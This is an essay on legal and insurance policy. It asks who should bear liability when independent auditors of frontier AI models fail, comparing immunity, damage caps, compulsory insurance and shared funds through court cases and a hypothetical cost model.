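In December 2007 a hacker planted malicious software on the corporate network of Heartland Payment Systems, which processes card payments. Heartland noticed within two days but didn't remove all of it. Trustwave was then examining Heartland, and in spring 2008 it reported that Heartland met the card industry's security standard. By May the software had reached the payment network, and the thieves eventually took more than 88 million card numbers. Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid their full limits of $20 million and $10 million.

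The insurers demanded the money back from Trustwave in 2018. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that they accused the company of professional malpractice. In 2019 a Delaware judge dismissed their claims for breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation and gross negligence because they had sued too late. The insurers could then rely only on Trustwave's contractual promises to reimburse Heartland for certain losses.

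In March 2024 the judge declined to decide the rest without a trial. The experts disagreed about how much of the network Trustwave should have examined. Heartland had also told Trustwave that it had found a weakness, without making clear that someone had already exploited it. A court would therefore have to separate the auditor's possible failures from the client's.

One of the contracts limited Trustwave's liability to its fees, which the insurers estimated at $80,000, or about 0.3% of what they had paid. The judge left open whether the limit applied to the promise to reimburse Heartland but held that it would be enforceable if it did. He reasoned that a security company does not become its client's insurer, and would have to charge far more to take on that role. By the time the insurers made their demand, almost ten years after the report, Trustwave had discarded its working papers. The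 FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to keep its working papers for only about half that long.

Another insurer, National Union, sued Trustwave, which had been hired to check the security of Euronet, a card processor. Euronet lost about two million card numbers in a breach after a software vendor failed to turn on encryption. In 2016 a Delaware court dismissed several claims but let others proceed to discovery, according to JD Supra. Another JD Supra summary, *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA. v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc*, explains that Delaware law does not imply a promise that an inspection company's report is accurate. The insurer could sue for breach of the inspection contract, but such contracts often limit damages.

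Third parties have had even less success. Trustwave told Target that the retailer met the card standard two months before thieves stole 40 million card numbers from it. Two banks sued both companies in 2014 and dropped the case about a week later without giving a reason, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

The casino owner Affinity Gaming got further as a client, though its suit was over a different kind of work. It had hired Trustwave to investigate and repair a breach, and another firm later found that Affinity's systems were still infected. *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (Trader, 2016) reports that a federal judge let Affinity sue for fraud and breach of contract. She dismissed its claim for negligent misrepresentation but allowed it to try again.

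No court appears to have ordered Trustwave to pay in any of these cases, though some may have ended in private settlements. In September 2025, a Chubb subsidiary sued Trustwave and the data company Congruity 360 to recover more than $500,000 it had paid after a ransomware attack on a staffing company. The insurer alleges that Congruity never set up the multifactor authentication its contract required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025). Lawyers writing in National Law Review (2025) see the suit as part of a trend of insurers checking whether a customer's security providers can be made to pay.

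### What auditor immunity would take away

Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's bar on "all claims for loss" from a catastrophe covers an insurer's subrogation claim. It also covers a claim for contribution, in which a developer that has compensated victims asks another party at fault to pay its share.

The exception for willful misconduct would not help either of them, because only the people physically harmed, or their representatives, can use it. An insurer that paid $50 million because an IVO had lied would have no claim. The insurer might argue that "loss" means the victims' harm and not later payments, since the bill doesn't define the word. But the immunity extends to claims "relating to" the catastrophe, so the argument looks weak.

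In the invented case, the damage is all to property and totals one dollar over $1 billion. The auditor was careless, and the developer was honest but liable. The developer's contract caps the auditor's liability at the $4 million fee.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Most it could recover from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | $50 million | $4 million |
| Auditor immunity | $50 million | Nothing |
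| Developer presumption that holds up | Legal costs only | Little or nothing |

Immunity costs this insurer at most 8% of its payout. It might cost nothing, because the developer would still be $950 million short, and in many states an insurer can't collect through subrogation until its policyholder has recovered its whole loss, unless the policy provides otherwise. Without a cap in the contract, immunity would matter more, because it could prevent the insurer from competing with the developer and the victims for the auditor's $30 million.

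### Would insurers charge more, or do their own checks?

Immunity could cost an insurer more by making the auditor less careful than by preventing the insurer from recovering money from the auditor. In the earlier model, immunity raises the yearly chance of disaster under the small auditor from about 1.4% to 1.7%. The insurer's average payout rises from $714,000 to $833,000 a year, and it loses up to $57,000 a year in recoveries, so its net cost rises by up to about 27%. With the large accounting firm, which would do careful work if victims could sue it, immunity raises the average payout from $50,000 to $833,000 a year.

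An insurer that understood this would charge more or give an IVO's favorable opinion no more weight than a pass from a lax auditor. But it might not notice, because it could go years without a claim. No insurer appears to have said publicly how it would respond to auditor immunity.

Insurers' current practice suggests that they would rely more on their own checks, such as Munich Re's tests and Beazley's questions to applicants. An insurer's approval is no guarantee either, since Trustwave was on the short list of acceptable forensics firms that Affinity's insurer gave it. The Claims Journal article, by two lawyers whose firm represents insurers, advises insurers to look closely at customers' vendor contracts for liability caps and waivers of subrogation. For a catastrophe, however, the FRONTIER Act would remove the subrogation claim whatever the contract said.

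Hiring a second assessor would save insurers money only if the coverage were large. Suppose the assessor cost $3 million a year and cut the chance of disaster from 1.7% to 0.1%. On a $50 million policy, that would save the insurer an average of about $783,000 a year, far less than the cost. The saving would match the cost if the insurers together covered about $190 million. OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage would be enough, if its insurers agreed to share the cost.

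The insurers would also do better to hire an assessor that had not examined the developer under the bill. The immunity covers any claim over a catastrophe involving a model the IVO assessed, so an IVO that had already examined the developer might be immune for its private work for the insurers too. Few firms are capable of this work, so finding another one could be difficult.

### The developer presumption and insured losses

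A presumption like the one in Ohio's bill would reduce what liability insurers pay, because fewer policyholders would be found liable. If the presumption defeated nine in ten claims against the hypothetical developer, the insurer's expected payout would fall from $50,000 a year to $5,000 plus the cost of defending the lawsuits. Competition should then lower the premium, and developers might buy less coverage.

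The presumption would also make an insurer care less about whether the system was safe and more about whether the verification was still valid and covered the right risk. An insurer that expects the presumption to defeat the claim has much less reason to press the developer to fix a fault than one facing the full $50 million, even if the IVO's standards are poor.

Ohio's exceptions would also fit badly with insurance. If a developer lost the presumption because it had misled the IVO, and it had misled its insurer in the same way, the insurer could rescind the policy. The victim could then sue the developer, but the developer would have no insurance. The policy would be most useful when the developer had been honest with its insurer but had failed to do something the IVO required, such as making a fix.

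Some of the savings would come from shifting costs to other insurers. Suppose a verified AI system damages a factory's machinery, and the factory's property insurer pays $10 million for repairs. That insurer takes over the factory's claim against the developer, and the presumption applies to the insurer as it would to the factory. Property insurers would therefore recover less from developers and bear more of the cost of AI accidents, and the factory's premium might rise because of a system it didn't build.

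## What else could keep auditors both solvent and careful?

Immunity keeps an auditor in business by cancelling the victims' claims. Legislators elsewhere have capped damages, required insurance, spread large losses across an industry or changed who pays the inspector, and any of these could work for AI auditors. We can use the earlier model to roughly compare their effects on care. In that model, the yearly chance of the disaster is one divided by the auditor's stake in millions of dollars, as long as the stake is at least $50 million. The small auditor could lose its own $10 million and a $60 million license, so the chance is 1.4%. With immunity it could lose only the license, and the chance rises to 1.7%.

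### A cap on damages

Germany now limits what an auditor owes for a careless audit to €16 million for a listed company and €1.5 million for most others. The rules differ widely across Europe. Leonard Kirscht compared them and found that some countries have special limits like Germany's while others rely on general law. In 2015, Greece's limit was tied to the audit fee, and Italy had no limit.

The earlier €4 million limit was about 0.2% of the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard's accounts. When German legislators raised the limit, they also removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies. They had written the limit mainly for claims by the audited company, which chose its auditor. Capping the claims of an injured hospital patient, who did not choose the auditor, would take away much more.

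In the invented case, a $16 million liability cap would do little to make the small auditor more careful. Its $20 million policy would pay the whole amount, so the auditor would risk only its license, as it does under immunity. Victims would at least get $16 million instead of nothing.

The cap would change the large accounting firm's behavior more. With $400 million to lose in court, the firm did the $3 million of work that a proper audit required. If it could lose only $16 million and its license, the cheapest careless option would cost it about $1.4 million on average, less than half the cost of a proper audit. To keep the firm careful, the cap would have to be about $330 million, more than 80 times the audit fee.

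The German exception for gross negligence could achieve the same thing with a much lower cap. A firm that did $0.4 million of testing on a job that needed $3 million would struggle to pass this off as an ordinary mistake, so its whole $400 million would be at risk again.

Insurers like liability caps because they know the most they can lose on one audit. An auditor could then buy enough insurance to cover the full amount, which might bring in firms that would otherwise stay away. But Germany's cap did not end the Big Four's dominance there.

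### Liability up to the insurance limit

In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the U.S. Congress passed the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell products and services meant to prevent or respond to terrorism. Once the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approves a product or service, its seller can owe no more than the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. DHS's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation* explains that Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to keep such technology off the market. The protection applies only to claims over an act of terrorism, and victims must sue in federal court.

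Under the DHS (2005) regulations, officials deciding how much insurance to require could consider the type of technology and the seller's existing insurance. They could require less than the maximum available if buying that much would "unreasonably distort the sales price" of the product. A second level of protection gives some sellers a defense that can defeat a claim entirely, unless they misled the department.

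DHS has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. No court appears to have decided how the liability limit works. The question came closest to a ruling after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts fired on a music festival in October 2017, killing dozens of people. MGM had hired a DHS-approved security company for the festival. In 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims, asking judges to rule that the Act barred their claims against MGM, although the government had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, mostly insurers' money, which left its argument unresolved.

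The Under Secretary could set an AI auditor's required insurance when granting its license. If the amount were $20 million, victims would collect $20 million and the small auditor would keep its own $10 million. The auditor would take no more care than under immunity unless its insurer could observe its work and set the premium accordingly. With such an insurer, the chance of disaster would be about 1.3%, and with $100 million of required insurance it would be 0.6%.

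The rule has a serious weakness in a field that insurers are leaving, because the liability limit depends on how much insurance a seller can buy at a reasonable price. If insurers excluded AI from professional policies, as some have begun to do, the required coverage could fall close to zero, and sellers would be effectively immune. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum, but then some auditors might be unable to get a license.

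### Insurance that assessors must carry

The EU AI Act requires assessors to have insurance but does not limit their liability. Article 31 covers notified bodies, the organizations that EU countries designate to check whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the law. Each must take out "appropriate" liability insurance, unless its government accepts the liability or does the assessment itself. The Act gives no amount, while the EU's medical device rules, which now cover certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland, are a little more specific and require insurance that matches the risk of the products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models don't need a notified body's approval, so Article 31 would not help someone harmed by a careless audit of such a model.

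If the small auditor had to carry $100 million of insurance, victims could collect up to $110 million from it and its insurer, compared with $30 million now. But insurance pays only when the auditor is legally liable, so in the breast implant cases a larger policy would not have helped Elisabeth Schmitt, who lost her lawsuit in Germany.

The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can see how much work the auditor does. On a $100 million policy, the insurer would expect to pay about $1.4 million a year if the auditor did only the $0.34 million of work it would choose for itself, and $100,000 a year if it did the full $3 million. An insurer that inspected the auditor's files could charge careful auditors a much lower premium, which in the model would cut the chance of disaster to 0.6%. An insurer that couldn't tell careful auditors from careless ones would have to charge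 everyone at least $1.4 million. That is more than the $1 million a careful auditor keeps from its fee, so careful auditors would be the first to leave.

An insurance requirement like this can quickly shut people out, as it did in Queensland when insurers stopped selling the policy that the state required building certifiers to have. Article 31 partly solves this problem by letting a government take on the liability itself. Taxpayers would then pay for the auditors' mistakes, and the government would need to check the auditors' work as an insurer would.

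### Making developers buy insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that insurers choose the auditor. In an AI Frontiers essay, he argues that IVOs that depend on developers for repeat business will judge them leniently, and that developers will seek out lenient IVOs, so competition will lower standards. A liability shield for developers makes this worse, because a company that would otherwise try to reduce every risk it could be sued over will do only what the shield requires.

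Supporters of IVOs answer that the government can revoke a lax IVO's license. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to overrule the IVO's technical judgments. If the government had that expertise, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

He would make frontier developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess the developer, set the price and keep monitoring, because its money would be at risk for as long as the policy ran. It could refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. The insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, but they would answer to a client that loses money when they are wrong. Officials would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. The developer would stay liable for the harm it caused.

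Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which answered to fire insurers in its early decades. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want strict tests. Frontier AI can hurt people who never bought it. He sees a closer match for it in car insurance, where insurers fund crash ratings that include how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians.

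He also suggests that insurers who lack data could charge more when a developer's risks are hard to judge, which would give the developer a reason to be open about them. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a big change, such as a major training run or the release of a model's weights.

The invented case supports much of this argument. If the developer had to carry $500 million of insurance, its insurer would lose $500 million in the disaster. If that insurer hired and supervised the auditor, it would pay for about $2.3 million of work, and the yearly chance of disaster would fall to 0.2%. No other arrangement here does better with an auditor this small.

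### When insurers don't want the risk

A legislature can't easily make insurers sell the coverage it requires developers to buy. Insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies, and Kevin Kalinich of Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one developer. So $500 million is close to the most insurance a law could require now, and it would cover half of the $1 billion loss.

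Capital would also make the policy expensive. If the insurer had to hold an extra $100 million to back it, and shareholders wanted an 8% annual return, the capital alone would cost $8 million a year. That is 0.16% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, but 1.6% for one with $500 million. Weil accepts that the price might force some companies to slow down or change direction. That makes sense if the price reflects danger, but less sense if it reflects insurers' shortage of capital.

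For worse disasters, Weil concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because both would be judgment-proof. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, removing most liability for assessments once the harm passes the Act's threshold. Weil expects the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better security and containment, to reduce extreme risks too. That seems right for theft of model weights and escaped agents, but less so for biological weapons, which need their own tests.

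A badly designed insurance requirement can also leave victims with little compensation. France required PIP, the breast implant maker, to carry liability insurance. The policy paid at most €3 million per claim and €10 million a year, and only for harm in France, although PIP had sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In 2020 the EU's top court held that EU law did not forbid limiting the coverage to harm in France.

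Trout expects insurers to exclude AI catastrophes once they notice how exposed they are. Large companies would then insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Smaller companies would have trouble finding coverage. He suggests AI companies form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Each would pay according to its risk and have a reason to check the others. If they refused, the government could require coverage and push insurers into a joint company to sell it. American nuclear plants use both kinds of insurer.

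A mutual insurer owned by about seven competing AI companies would know more about frontier AI than any outside insurer. But its members might go easy on one another, since each will be inspected in turn. Trout thinks no single member would control the board. That protects better against one bad company than against leniency shared by all the members.

CSIS replies to Weil that rating agencies had no real supervisor before the financial crisis, whereas IVOs would work under a public license. It adds that state bills bar IVO staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them, and that an insurer relying on an IVO would still risk its own money. These are good points about bribery and supervision, but they don't address Weil's complaint about repeat business, because the IVO would still want next year's fee. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS research.

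Compulsory insurance also depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance would probably not work without liability. A presumption like Ohio's would therefore undercut an insurance requirement.

### A public backstop

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance. Private insurers would not cover reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, bringing total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators have never had to make these shared contributions.

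CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI. It cites an industry report that sketches about $500 million in private coverage, then a shared industry fund in the low tens of billions, with federal money above that. The federal part is less definite in the nuclear system than CSIS suggests. The law now guarantees no fixed sum of federal money for a commercial reactor accident, and Congress would have to decide what to do.

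AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Splitting a $20 billion fund among seven developers would cost each about $2.9 billion, more than half the yearly revenue of a company at the $5 billion threshold. The invented $1 billion disaster would be easier to manage, since each would owe about $71 million after the developer's $500 million policy paid out, and victims would be paid in full. Weil supports this kind of shared liability partly because each developer would then care how safely its rivals worked.

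CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but wait to activate it until there is better data on AI incidents and on which losses insurers refuse. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated. CSIS answers that in that case the backstop would cost nothing, but this is true only if having a backstop doesn't make companies careless. The industry report warns that the federal terrorism insurance program works as a subsidy and may have encouraged risk-taking. CSIS would therefore use public money only for losses beyond what the industry's own money covers.

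Congress would also have to define the event that triggers payment. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack that cost it about $1.4 billion was an act of war, and they did not settle until January 2024. Without a clear definition in an AI backstop, victims could wait just as long.

Under Price-Anderson, the operator's insurance also covers anyone else who is legally liable for the accident, including suppliers and contractors. Trout (2024) goes further and proposes a compulsory government program in which developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run and would be the only parties liable. Either approach would protect an auditor from ruin and still pay victims. However, the auditor would again have only its license at stake, so someone else would have to check its work, and the company selling the first $500 million of insurance would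 have the best reason to do so.

### A common fund for audit fees

Paying auditors from a shared fund would reduce their incentive to be lenient. Anthropic (2026) suggests government funding or a common industry fund, so that an evaluator doesn't depend on any one developer. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. Seven audits a year at $4 million each would cost the fund only $28 million annually.

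A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could make audits much more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

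The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the shared fund. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because a fund removes an auditor's reason to please the client but doesn't make it run the tests. In the model, an auditor with a guaranteed fee would still do only $0.34 million of work, because it could keep the rest of the fee. A judgment about catastrophic risk is also much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

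Shared funding would probably bring in more auditors. METR, which has not taken fees from developers for its evaluations, could be paid without changing that policy. Victims could still sue the auditor, as they can now, and nothing would change for the auditor's insurer except that a less lenient auditor should have fewer claims.

Anthropic's framework also says that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law, but it does not discuss whether victims could sue the evaluators. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for audits and for evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders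 would run the mandatory tests under his proposal.

Amodei writes that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, that courts should divide responsibility by fault, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The passage doesn't mention evaluators. Dividing responsibility by fault would normally make a careless evaluator pay its share, but a licensed tester deciding whether to take the work would want that written into the law.

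### Who would pay the $1 billion

In this table, the auditor was careless, and the developer is liable and able to pay. The last column gives the yearly chance of disaster with the small auditor. The lower figure assumes that the auditor's insurer can see the auditor's work and price the policy to match. In the two rows with a $500 million policy, the lower figure assumes that the developer's insurer hires and supervises the auditor.

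| Arrangement | Auditor and its insurer | Developer's insurer | Developer's own funds | Other developers | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $30 million | $50 million | $920 million | Nothing | 1.1–1.4% |
| Full immunity | Nothing | $50 million | $950 million | Nothing | 1.7% |
| $16 million cap | $16 million | $50 million | $934 million | Nothing | 1.3–1.7% |
| Liability limited to $20 million of required insurance | $20 million | $50 million | $930 million | Nothing | 1.3–1.7% |
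| Auditor must carry $100 million | $110 million | $50 million | $840 million | Nothing | 0.6–1.4% |
| Developer must carry $500 million | $30 million | $500 million | $470 million | Nothing | 0.2–1.4% |
| Price-Anderson pattern | Nothing | $500 million | $71 million | $429 million | 0.2–1.7% |
| Common fund for audit fees | $30 million | $50 million | $920 million | Nothing | 1.1–1.4% |

If the developer went bankrupt, victims would lose most or all of what the developer owed from its own funds. They would be left with $66 million under the cap and $530 million if the developer had to carry insurance. The model also leaves out pressure from clients, so it doesn't count the common fund's benefit of making auditors less lenient.

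Most of these arrangements can work together. A damage cap could match the insurance that auditors must carry, with an exception for gross negligence so that large firms would still risk their own money. Limiting the auditor's liability would cost victims much less if the developer had $500 million of insurance, and a shared industry fund could cover losses above that policy's limit. Congress would have to decide whether the fund or the insurer chose the auditor. It could let the fund pay for the assessments that the FRONTIER Act requires and leave insurers to do their own checks, although there may be too few qualified firms to do both.

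Some of these measures would interfere with each other. Compulsory developer insurance would achieve little alongside a strong developer presumption. If auditors had to carry $100 million in coverage and developers $500 million, both policies could pay out after the same disaster. Insurers willing to risk $500 million on one developer would probably count the auditor's policy toward that total, so one of the two requirements would have to be smaller.
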